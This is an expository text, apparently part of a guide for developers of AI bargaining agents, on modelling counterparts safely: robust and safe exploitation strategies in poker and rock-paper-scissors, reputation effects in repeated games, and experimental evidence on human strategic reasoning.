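Suppose the agent is playing rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round and suspects that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of $0.25 a round. Rock breaks even and scissors loses $0.25. The best response is to play paper every time, but if the suspicion is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, the agent loses $1 a round.

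Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the losses from such mistakes in two-player poker. They watched seven programs play, typically for five million hands each, and modeled each program by how often it took each action. They then computed an approximate best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

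Each best response that Johanson and colleagues built beat the program it targeted but usually lost to the other programs. The near-equilibrium program beat a weak program called A60, but six of the seven best responses lost to A60 because they were built to exploit other programs. Even a small change in the opponent reduced a response's winnings. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one still beat the other, but won about 30% less than the response built for that opponent.

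### Averaging over several types

An agent that is unsure of its counterpart's type can give each type a probability and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. This can lead to a different action from a best response to the likeliest type. Suppose A thinks that B is careful with probability 0.9 and always picks the better outcome, or careless with probability 0.1 and picks at random. An A who considered only the careful type would take the risk. But the mixture gives

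p = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

which is below the threshold of 0.964, so A should play safe.

Now suppose A learns that B faced a similar choice once before and chose well. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have chosen well, and rescales:

P(careful) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.947

p = 0.947 × 1 + 0.053 × 0.5 = 0.974

A single observation has raised p above the threshold, so A should now take the risk. If B had chosen badly, A would have known that B was careless, and p would have fallen to 0.5.

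The update is this fast only because A allowed for two types. An agent with no list of types might start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n good choices and no bad ones, its estimate of p is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it needs 26 good choices in a row to reach the threshold. This starting belief is the simplest member of the Dirichlet family of distributions, which Ganzfried and Sun (2016) describe as a natural choice for modelling a poker opponent. They prefer a full distribution over strategies to a single estimate because the opponent's actual strategy is very unlikely to match the estimate exactly.

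An agent that considers only a few types of counterpart can learn quickly which one it faces, but the true type may not be among them. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the agent's beliefs can also be wrong because the starting probabilities came from data about a different population or because the counterpart changed.

Li and colleagues use matching pennies to measure the risk of trusting a belief about the opponent's strategy. They calculate the gap between the agent's average payoff and what it could have earned by knowing that strategy. If the agent fully trusts its belief, the gap is zero when the belief is right. When the belief is wrong, the agent may lose $1 where it could have won $1, a gap of $2. If the agent ignores its belief and randomises, the gap is at most $1 in either case. If it follows its belief a fraction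 w of the time and randomises otherwise, the gap is at most 1 − w dollars when the belief is right and 1 + w dollars when it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on this tradeoff, in which lowering the first limit raises the second by the same amount.

### Setting a limit on the loss

The third move in rock-paper-scissors allows a better trade-off between limiting losses and exploiting the opponent. McCracken and Bowling proposed that the agent set a limit, ε, on how far its average payoff may fall below the payoff it could guarantee itself. They call strategies within this limit ε-safe, and the agent picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. A closely related term is exploitability, which is how much a strategy can lose, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent that is worst for it.

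Suppose the agent is willing to risk losing $0.10 a round against the player it suspects of favoring rock. It can start from the equilibrium strategy and move 0.1 of probability from scissors to paper. This does twice as well as the more obvious method of playing paper outright 10% of the time and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time.

| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the suspicion is right | Worst average loss |
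|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Paper blended into equilibrium | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Scissors reduced, paper increased | 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The blend loses $0.10 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors and breaks even against one who always plays paper. The last strategy in the table loses $0.10 a round to each of them but wins $0.20 a round against one who always plays rock. No strategy within the limit can win more against that opponent, because any strategy's average payoffs against the three constant opponents add up to zero. An agent that loses at most $0.10 a round to each of two opponents can therefore win at most $0.20 a round from the third.

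In larger games, searching through the ε-safe strategies takes too much computation. Johanson and colleagues avoid this search with a method they call the restricted Nash response. They imagine an opponent who must follow the agent's model with probability c and may play anything the rest of the time. The agent plays its equilibrium strategy for this modified game, which is ordinary equilibrium play when c = 0 and a best response to the model when c = 1.

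In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent should ignore its suspicion that the opponent favors rock as long as c is below two-thirds, because the opponent is then free to add enough paper and scissors to hide that preference completely. When c is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, the agent plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, which gains 0.17 if the model is right and risks losing 0.33. Above eight-ninths, it always plays paper.

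Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy with the same limit on losses. It is a best response in the modified game, where the opponent must sometimes follow the model and is otherwise free. If an equally safe strategy earned more against the model, it would earn more in this game whenever the opponent had to follow the model. It would earn at least as much the rest of the time, because the free opponent already holds the restricted Nash response to its worst result. The restricted Nash response would then not be a best response, which contradicts its definition.

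For the poker programs, Johanson and colleagues chose c so that each response could lose only about 100 units a hand. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units a hand. The table shows average winnings in these units. A80 is another weak program.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 41 | 56 |
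| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Best response to A80 | −557 | 1,048 | −148 |
| Restricted Nash response to A80 | 22 | 293 | 46 |

The restricted responses gave up much of the profit from the opponent each was designed to exploit, but avoided the heavy losses. Three of the seven still averaged less overall than the near-equilibrium program.

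Restricted responses did better when an agent could switch between them. Johanson and colleagues gave one player four restricted responses and an algorithm that chose among them based on results. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs that none of the four responses targeted, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A player that switched between four ordinary best responses did poorly against the same two programs. Developers can also build this kind of caution into the learning algorithm.

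### Staking only what the counterpart has given away

A fixed limit of $0.10 a round still lets an opponent who has worked out the agent's strategy collect $0.10 every round. McCracken and Bowling therefore raise the limit when the agent's strategy does better than the guaranteed payoff against the opponent's moves, and lower it when the strategy does worse. They also give the agent a declining extra allowance each round, which in rock-paper-scissors is $1 in the first round, $0.50 in the second, $0.33 in the third and so on. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to about $7.50, which is the most the agent can lose on average over the series.

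McCracken and Bowling added this safeguard to each of the 24 prediction programs. Fifteen scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. Five of the original programs had lost overall, but all 24 won overall with the safeguard. The weakest programs gained most because they misjudged their opponents most often.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) removed the starting allowance in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. The agent may risk only what its opponent has already given away through mistakes, so on average it never does worse than the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without putting this value at risk, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

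The method depends on what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against an agent that randomises evenly. The agent can gain from the player who favours rock only by leaving equilibrium, which is risky, so it cannot exploit anyone in this game with complete safety.

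Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that loses $1 to each of the other three. An opponent who plays it once gives the agent $1. The agent can then play paper with certainty for one round, because at worst it loses the $1 it was given.

The agent has to count only what its strategy earns on average against the opponent's move, not what it wins by luck. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors at random, wins a dollar by luck, and then risks that dollar by playing paper. An opponent who expects this plays scissors and wins the dollar back. When the agent's random play loses, the agent doesn't recover the money, so it falls behind over many series.

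Ganzfried and Sandholm's method requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini adapted it to approximate ones. Their agent first works out how much its starting strategy could lose to the worst opponent, and then exploits mistakes without ever risking a worse average result than that. This is a weaker promise, but one that an agent can keep with any starting strategy. (Whether an assistant ought to profit from other people's mistakes at all is a separate question.)

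### Where the guarantees end

These methods were designed for two players with directly opposed interests, where a mistake by one can only help an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. In Beard and Beil's game, if A takes the risk and B makes a mistake, A gets 6.75 less than the safe option pays, so A cannot assume that mistakes will help it. Limiting losses does not help much either, because if A accepts an average loss of 0.1, it can take the risk only 1.5% of the time, which gains at most 0.004.

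In bargaining, choosing the action with the best worst case can leave an agent without a deal. Suppose again that two sides each claim part of $100 and get nothing if the claims add up to more than $100. The counterpart might claim the full $100, so the worst outcome of any claim is that the agent gets nothing. The worst-case rule therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer a claim of $50 to one of $95. If making a claim costs $1, an agent following the rule would stay out of the negotiation.

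The same thing happens when the user has a fallback. Suppose a dealer offers $80 for the user's bicycle, but the offer lapses if the agent approaches a private buyer who might pay $120. Under the worst-case rule, the agent always sells to the dealer. Under the threshold formula, it approaches the private buyer if the chance of a sale is at least 80/120, or two-thirds, assuming the unsold bicycle is worth nothing to the user.

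An agent can still protect its user by refusing any deal that is worse than walking away. But to decide how much to ask for, it has to estimate how the counterpart will respond.

### Counterparts that feign weakness or think one step further

A counterpart may be trying to predict the agent while the agent is trying to predict it. McCracken and Bowling give the example of fictitious play, in which the agent counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. An opponent who knows this can do the same calculation and play whatever beats the agent's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent can win nearly every round while playing each move about a third of the time, which looks like random play to an agent that tracks only the frequencies.

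A counterpart can also lose on purpose. It might play rock for 20 rounds at $1 each, until the agent learns to answer with paper, then play scissors when the stake rises to $100. A Bayesian agent has no protection against this unless its list of types includes a player who is setting a trap. Such a player behaves exactly like the rock-heavy type until the stake rises, so the agent cannot tell the two apart in the early rounds. An agent that stakes only earlier gifts is safer, because on average the counterpart cannot win more from the trap than it lost setting it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* points out that protecting against deception and tolerating modelling errors are different requirements, and that most earlier methods were good at only one of them.

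Thinking one step further than the counterpart is not a reliable rule. In rock paper scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so a player who thinks three steps ahead makes the same move as one who does not think ahead at all. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, written by someone who spent several years building programs for the game, describes a constant tension between predicting the opponent and remaining unpredictable.

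An agent's bargaining rule can change which counterparts it meets. Suppose an agent is negotiating how to split $100 and always gives the best response to the type of counterpart it faces. If a counterpart insists on $90 and will clearly never move, the best response is to accept $10. Once people know this, they have an incentive to send a negotiator that never moves, or to pretend they cannot move. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to remove this incentive. It adapts to several classes of opponent, but switches to a policy that enforces a fair split if it finds evidence of exploitation. The agent loses some deals with counterparts who really are inflexible, but gives others less reason to act that way.

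### Slight doubt about rationality can sustain cooperation

In repeated games, even a small doubt about a player's rationality can change what rational players do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

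Suppose two players repeat this game 1,000 times, and it is common knowledge that both are rational and care only about their own points. Both defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They earn nothing, although each would have earned 1,000 points if both had always cooperated.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) added the assumption that the counterpart is slightly unsure how the agent reasons. The agent is rational and selfish, but the counterpart believes there is a small probability q that it can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then repeating the counterpart's previous move.

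If the agent defects after the counterpart has cooperated, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so the agent gets at most 1.5 points from that round onwards. The counterpart can cooperate until the agent defects. With n rounds left, this earns the counterpart at least qn − 1 points on average, which is a lot when n is large. The agent therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat and continuing to cooperate.

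Kreps and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium of the kind they study, a rational agent is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while the number of rounds left is more than

(2a − 4b + 2q) / q

where a is the lone defector's payoff and b is the payoff of the player it takes advantage of. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, this comes to 72 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the agent plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. With q = 0.01 it comes to 702. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues add that their limits are loose, so there may be much less defection than this.

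Even if the counterpart knows that the agent is rational, the agent will still imitate tit-for-tat if it is not sure that the counterpart knows this, and the counterpart will go along with it. This happens because the agent's rationality is not common knowledge.

Whether the players cooperate also depends on what each suspects about the other. Kreps and colleagues show that both players defect throughout if the counterpart suspects only that the agent enjoys mutual cooperation and everyone knows that the counterpart is selfish. If each suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation is possible but not certain. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model with human subjects in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of the subjects' play.

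An agent that treats its counterpart as a perfect reasoner, and assumes the counterpart does the same, would defect in the first round and lose nearly all the gains from cooperation. It can avoid this without deceiving anyone if its developer commits it to tit-for-tat and the counterpart knows this, because a rational counterpart will then cooperate until the last round.

### Copies of the same model

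The threshold formula and Bayesian averaging both treat the counterpart's choice as independent of the agent's. This assumption can fail when the same language model runs on both sides. Two copies with identical instructions and no randomness will make the same choice. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, they either both get 1 or both get 0, so neither can exploit the other.

Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice does not cause the copy's choice, so it should defect. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should also consider what its choice reveals about the copy's choice, so it should cooperate.

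Even on the evidential view, a high rate of agreement is not a reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent and its copy each cooperate 90% of the time, using separate random draws. They agree in 82% of rounds, but the agent's choice is no evidence of the copy's. Cooperating earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and defecting earns 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Suppose instead that the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 2s − 1 and defecting earns 1.5(1 − s), so cooperating is better on the evidential view if s is above 0.71. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to change the agent's choice through something it shares with the copy, such as the wording of the rules, and see whether the copy's choice changes too.

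Two agents built on the same model often differ in practice because they have different users, instructions and private information. But they may still share habits, and the effect of this depends on the game. When two agents each claim a share of $100, both get nothing if both claim $70. If they are certain to make the same claim, the best one is $50. In other games, the agents must avoid making the same choice, as when two delivery agents pick between two narrow roads. If they reason identically and without randomness, they will pick the same road, so each needs its own random draw.

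Shared habits also matter when an agent faces many counterparts. When players are independent, their mistakes partly cancel out, so the average is fairly predictable. But if 99 counterparts all run the same model, they may all make the same mistake. In the guessing game, an agent might give equal odds to all 99 playing 0 and all 99 playing 50. The expected average is then 25, but if the agent answers with two-thirds of that, about 17, it loses if they all play 0 and wins if they all play 50. The agent could learn almost everything about how the other 98 will play by watching one of them play beforehand.

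## What experiments with people show

An agent can base its first estimate of how people behave on experiments in which people play short games against each other for money. Nagel's guessing game is a useful starting point because she varied the target. Four groups tried to hit two-thirds of the average guess, three tried to hit half of it, and three tried to hit four-thirds of it.

A player who starts from 50 and reasons one step would guess 33 when the target is two-thirds of the average and 25 when it is half. Two steps would give 22 and 12.5. In both conditions, almost half of the players' first guesses were close to one of these steps, and at most one in ten players went further. Nobody guessed 0. The best guess was about 25 with two-thirds and 13.5 with a half. Both are close to two steps, so many players did nearly as well as they could have.

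Chess players are used to looking several moves ahead, but their guesses in the two-thirds game are not very different from other people's. In ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, the average guess was 32.2 and the winning number was 21.5. The cognitive hierarchy model with its default of 1.5 steps predicts a winning number of 22.3.

### Telling rules apart with 16 games

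A guess of 22 is not enough to tell how a player reasoned. A level-2 player would guess 22.2, but so would a player who rules out the dominated guesses above 66.7 and expects the others to pick at random from the rest, averaging 33.3.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed games in which such rules lead to different guesses. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times the other player's guess. Suppose the first player can guess from 100 to 500 and has a target of 0.7, while the partner's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3. A level-1 first player expects the partner to guess at random, which averages 600, and so guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 first player expects a level-1 partner, who would expect an average guess of 300 and answer 1.3 × 300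 = 390, and so guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273.

| Rule the first player follows | Guess |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 420 |
| Level 2 | 273 |
| Level 3 | 382 |
| Rule out the partner's dominated guesses, then expect a random one | 333 |
| Equilibrium | 210 |

In the experiment, 88 students played 16 games of this kind, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Players chose from at least 200 whole numbers in every game, so nobody would repeatedly match a rule's exact prediction by luck. Yet 43 of the students matched a single rule's prediction exactly in at least 7 of the 16 games. Of these, 20 followed the level-1 rule, 12 followed level 2, 3 followed level 3 and 8 followed equilibrium. None of the 43 followed the rule of deleting dominated guesses first.

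Costa-Gomes and Crawford also hid the ranges and targets on the screen until a student looked them up, and recorded what each student looked at. They could reliably classify 55 of the 88 students from their guesses and searches, and only 10 of those 55 played equilibrium. They conclude that the 35 students who matched a level-k rule understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs, but had too simple a picture of their partners.

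That conclusion may depend on how carefully the experimenters prepared the students. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had 116 students play six games of the same type. Only 14% of their guesses exactly matched level 1, 2 or 3 or equilibrium, compared with 49% in the earlier data. Georganas and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the instructions. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer ones, followed by a test in which students had to calculate best responses for themselves and their partners. The people an agent meets in a marketplace have not passed such a test, so the agent should expect them to follow the rules less exactly than the students in 2006 did.

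### A game that invites step-by-step reasoning

People may stop after one or two steps of reasoning in guessing games because the games are confusing. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) uses a game meant to make each further step easy. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The natural starting point is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

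Even here, people rarely took more than three steps. Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with the 45% expected in equilibrium. When asked after the game to explain their choices in writing, almost all of that 74% described step-by-step reasoning. The 20% who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed. Only one student described a fourth step.

Arad and Rubinstein then tested two explanations for why people stop. The first was that 20 may not have been an obvious enough starting point, so in one variant a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The second was that people may not have wanted to give up another certain shekel with each step, so in the other variant every number below 20 pays 17 plus the possible bonus, and choosing 16 costs no more than choosing 19.

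| Version | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 11–16 | Best choice against these players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 20% | 17, worth 23.0 |
| Bonus for 20 against 11 | 13% | 47% | 22% | 10% | 7% | 18, worth 27.4 |
| No extra cost per step | 15% | 40% | 21% | 9% | 16% | 18, worth 25.0 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. In the original version, for example, a player who asks for 17 wins the bonus when paired with one of the 30% who ask for 18, and so receives 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average.

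In both variants, people took fewer steps than in the original. Arad and Rubinstein think the changes drew attention to 20, so more players expected others to choose it and chose 19 themselves. They conclude that people stop because they do not believe others will take more than two steps.

The limit of about three steps held across versions, but the share of people who took each number of steps changed. An agent that applied the original percentages to the first variant would ask for 17 and earn 21.4 shekels on average, 6 less than if it asked for 18. The cognitive hierarchy model has a similar problem, since the average that best fits the original version is 2.36 steps, well above the default of 1.5.

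### When people miss a choice that cannot lose

In the two-person guessing game, 0 always wins or ties. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority of people still do not choose 0, even in a sophisticated group.

Their companion paper, *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (2007), reports that only 13 of 132 first-year students in Barcelona chose 0 in the first round of the two-player game, while 28 chose a number above 50. Their first guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who started with the many-player game. Most students seem to have overlooked the difference between the two games, including that their own guess makes up half of the average when there are two players.

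This is a problem for level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. In their usual versions, only level-0 players choose weakly dominated actions, so about nine-tenths of the students would have to be level 0. Similarly, when Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of one of their guessing games so that it had a dominant choice, few students chose it, and the overall pattern of guesses hardly changed. Some people who appear to be best responding to a naive opponent may simply be multiplying a plausible number by the target.

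Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2009), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, blame people's failure to choose the dominant strategy in a two-person game on the way experimenters present the game. They found that many people did not understand how the choices led to payoffs. When the researchers put an equivalent game in a familiar setting, people chose the dominant strategy.

Chou and colleagues argue convincingly that these mistakes do not show a general inability to reason strategically. But an agent needs to predict what its counterpart will do, and a person who has misread the rules of an auction will bid badly even if they reason well. Misreading is probably more common with an unfamiliar pricing scheme than with ordinary haggling. An agent may be able to make a person's choices more predictable by explaining plainly what each option pays.

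### Payoffs that should make no difference

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) pairs games in which people play close to equilibrium with slightly altered versions in which they do not. One set uses matching pennies. Row receives 80 cents and Column 40 if they play Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Otherwise, Row receives 40 and Column 80. Goeree and Holt then changed only what Row earns from Top and Left.

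| Row's payoff from Top and Left | Top in equilibrium | Top observed | Left in equilibrium | Left observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

As in the earlier lopsided game, Row's own payoff has no effect on how often Row plays Top in equilibrium. But people in Row's position went after the large prize and avoided the small one. People in Column's position seem to have expected this, and ended up close to their equilibrium frequencies. An agent in Column's position could expect the same behavior from Row. If it always played Right in the 320-cent game, it would average 78 cents against these people, compared with 74 for the equilibrium mixture.

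People also respond to payoffs that matter only if someone makes a mistake. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more pays a penalty to the one who claimed less. A player always earns the most by claiming 1 less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 180, nearly 80% of the 50 participants claimed 180. With a penalty of 5, about the same share claimed 300.

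The size of the penalty changes how much a player loses by claiming too much. If one player claims 300 and the other 180, the first receives 175 with the small penalty of 5 and nothing with the large one. With the small penalty, an agent that claims 180 can never receive more than 185, although it could earn over 290 by claiming slightly less than people who ask for 300. Quantal response models can explain this pattern, just as they explain the high prices in the two-seller game.

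Goeree and Holt found the same sensitivity in a game like Beard and Beil's, in which the first player can take a safe option or rely on the second player to choose well. When a bad choice would have cost the second player a lot, most first players took the risk, and every second player they relied on chose well. When it would have cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players chose the safe option. When Goeree and Holt made nearly all the payoffs five times larger but kept the cost of the second player's mistake at 2 cents, 80% of first players chose the safe option. People therefore seem to consider a counterpart's incentive to be careful, as they should according to the threshold calculation in the previous section.

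When a game has several equilibria, which one people choose can depend on how much they would lose by making a mistake. In one game, two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170. Both receive the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. If the cost per unit is below 1, any effort level that both players choose is an equilibrium. With a cost of 0.1, most people chose the maximum, because they had little to lose if their partner did less. With a cost of 0.9, most chose the minimum or close to it.

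Bargaining adds concerns about fairness. Suppose one person proposes a split of $5, and if the other refuses, the sum shrinks to $2 and the other makes a final proposal. Since the second person could then demand nearly all of the $2, the first should in theory demand $3. The average demand was $2.83. If the sum shrinks to $0.50 instead, the first person should demand $4.50, but the average was only $3.38, and refusals were common. In another experiment, Goeree and Holt also gave people unequal sums to keep regardless of the outcome, chosen so that the equilibrium would make total earnings even more unequal. Demands then moved in the opposite direction from the theory's predictions. An agent can therefore misjudge a demand if it does not know what else each side receives.

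### Is a person's level a stable trait?

An agent that deals with the same person repeatedly could try to estimate that person's level in one game and use the estimate in the next. Georganas and colleagues tested this by having their students play four undercutting games as well as the six guessing games.

In the simplest undercutting game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by choosing 4 when the other chooses a higher number, or by choosing exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player chooses 3, a level-3 player chooses 2, and players at higher levels choose 1, which is also the equilibrium. A single choice therefore indicates a player's level fairly clearly.

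People's levels were moderately persistent across the undercutting games but not at all persistent across the guessing games. Knowing which of two students had reasoned further in one guessing game did not help predict which would reason further in the next. This rules out a weaker version of the idea, in which games differ in difficulty but the same people always take the most steps.

Georganas and colleagues also gave the students five short tests, including intelligence questions, a digit-memory test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores generally did not predict the students' levels, so an agent should not assume that a person who seems clever will play at a high level.

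Some evidence suggests that levels are more stable in other games. Georganas and colleagues mention a set of 22 games in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half. An agent could therefore learn something from a long record, though most of the variation remains unexplained. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the form of the game affects which one they use. For example, people may be more likely to look for a best response when they see a table of payoffs than when they see a page of ranges and targets.

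A person's apparent level can also change with the opponent. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed how sophisticated people believed the other players were in the two-thirds guessing game. Guesses depended heavily on these beliefs, so a person may be able to reason further than their guess suggests. In newspaper contests, according to Grosskopf and Nagel, almost half of the readers who commented on their guesses identified 0 as the equilibrium, but 80% of these readers chose a higher number because they expected others to do so.

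Georganas and colleagues looked for the same effect by having each student play against a randomly chosen student, against the student with the highest test scores and against the student with the lowest. Some students changed their choices against the highest scorer, but neither their test scores nor their levels predicted which students would. A level estimated from a person's games with other people may therefore no longer apply once that person learns they are facing an AI agent, and the agent has no reliable way to tell whether it does.

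Incentives may also affect how many steps people reason. Each step takes effort, and a person may stop when the possible gain no longer seems worth it. If so, the same person could reason further about a house than about a second-hand lamp, and further against an opponent who seems likely to think hard. In the traveler's dilemma, people played much closer to equilibrium when the penalty was large. That result fits this account, but it fits quantal response just as well, because a larger penalty also makes errors more expensive. The version of the 11–20 game with no extra cost per step does not settle the matter either, because it removed the shekel that a player gives up with each step but not the effort of thinking.

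Population averages are a safer starting point than labels on individuals, although they also vary between games. In the four undercutting games, the share of level-1 play stayed between 28% and 33%. In the six guessing games, it ranged from 37% to 71%, and the share of level-0 play ranged from under 1% to 43%. An agent should therefore take its starting distribution from the games most similar to the current one. It can then adjust that distribution based on a person's earlier choices, but only slightly if they were made in a different kind of game.

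### Predicting choices the models have not seen

An agent's developer needs to know how well a model predicts new data. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared how well the main models do this in 2010, and again in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, using data from ten experiments. They fitted each model to part of the data and measured how much probability it assigned to the choices in the rest.

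Quantal level-k predicted people's choices best overall, ahead of plain level-k and quantal response equilibrium. So an agent that can use only one general model of people should probably choose one that allows for both wrong beliefs and noisy choices.

Quantal level-k predicts people's choices well, but its parameters may not describe how they think. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the best-fitting values did not make sense under the model's own interpretation. They then tried many variations and found a simpler one that predicted better. It is a form of quantal cognitive hierarchy in which all players have the same precision, the share of level-0 players has its own parameter, and the other levels follow a Poisson distribution. A developer can use such a model to forecast choices without believing that a particular counterpart is at level 2.

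In 2016, Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown trained a neural network to predict people's choices directly from a table of payoffs. It predicted significantly better than the best earlier model, in which experts had specified the features that attract level-0 players, such as a high worst-case payoff or a fair outcome. So the choices contained regularities that the experts had missed.

In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games. Their network also predicted choices better than the leading theories. To find out why, they modified it so that they could interpret its parts. They found that people's ability to choose a best response and to reason about what the other player will do depends on the complexity of the game.

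This is a reason for an agent's developer not to use the same precision and distribution of levels for every deal. When the options are hard to compare, people are likely to choose more noisily and to think less accurately about the other side. A neural network can learn such differences from enough examples, but those experiments gave every player a complete table of payoffs. A network trained on such tables would need to know what the other person's options are worth to them, which the agent may not know in an ordinary negotiation.

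### What changes with experience

Most of these results describe how people play a game the first time. In Nagel's experiment, people saw everyone's guesses after each round, and their own guesses fell quickly. In the four groups that aimed for two-thirds of the average, each group's median guess started between 28 and 35 and fell to between 3 and 10 in the fourth round.

Nagel found little evidence that this came from people learning to reason further. They seem to have started from the previous round's average rather than from 50. Two steps from that starting point remained the most common depth in every round. A player who takes two steps from the last average multiplies it by 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The table below applies this rule to the averages of the four groups.

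| Round | Average guess | Two-thirds of the average | Guess two steps from the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The rule stays close to the target throughout, while a fixed guess of 25 and the equilibrium guess of 0 would both miss it widely in most rounds. Individual groups varied more. By the fourth round, the average guess was 3 in one group and 17 in another, so an agent would do better to follow its own group than the overall pattern.

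Nagel's simple explanation for how people adjust their guesses requires no theory of what the other players are thinking. A player whose guess was too high relative to the previous average tends to guess lower relative to the new average, and a player whose guess was too low tends to guess higher. This described 73% of the changes among players who had not won.

How much people learn from playing a game depends on the feedback they get. Grosskopf and Nagel had pairs play the two-person guessing game ten times with different kinds of feedback. When players saw their partner's number, 74% chose 0 by the tenth round. When they learned only whether they had won, 26% did, hardly more than the 25% of players who received no feedback. An agent should therefore not assume that an experienced counterpart has learned to play well. Someone who has lost many sealed-bid auctions without seeing the winning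 bids may have learned very little from them.

Good play can also come from imitation or trial and error. After the ten rounds, the pairs who had seen each other's numbers moved on to the many-player game, and most raised their guesses. Raising a guess can make sense there, because 0 is not safe against many opponents, but it can never help in the two-person game. Yet another group, who played the games in the opposite order, also raised their guesses when they moved to the two-person game. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people had mostly adapted to what they saw without working out why 0 wins. A counterpart who plays well in a familiar game may therefore start making mistakes again when the rules change.

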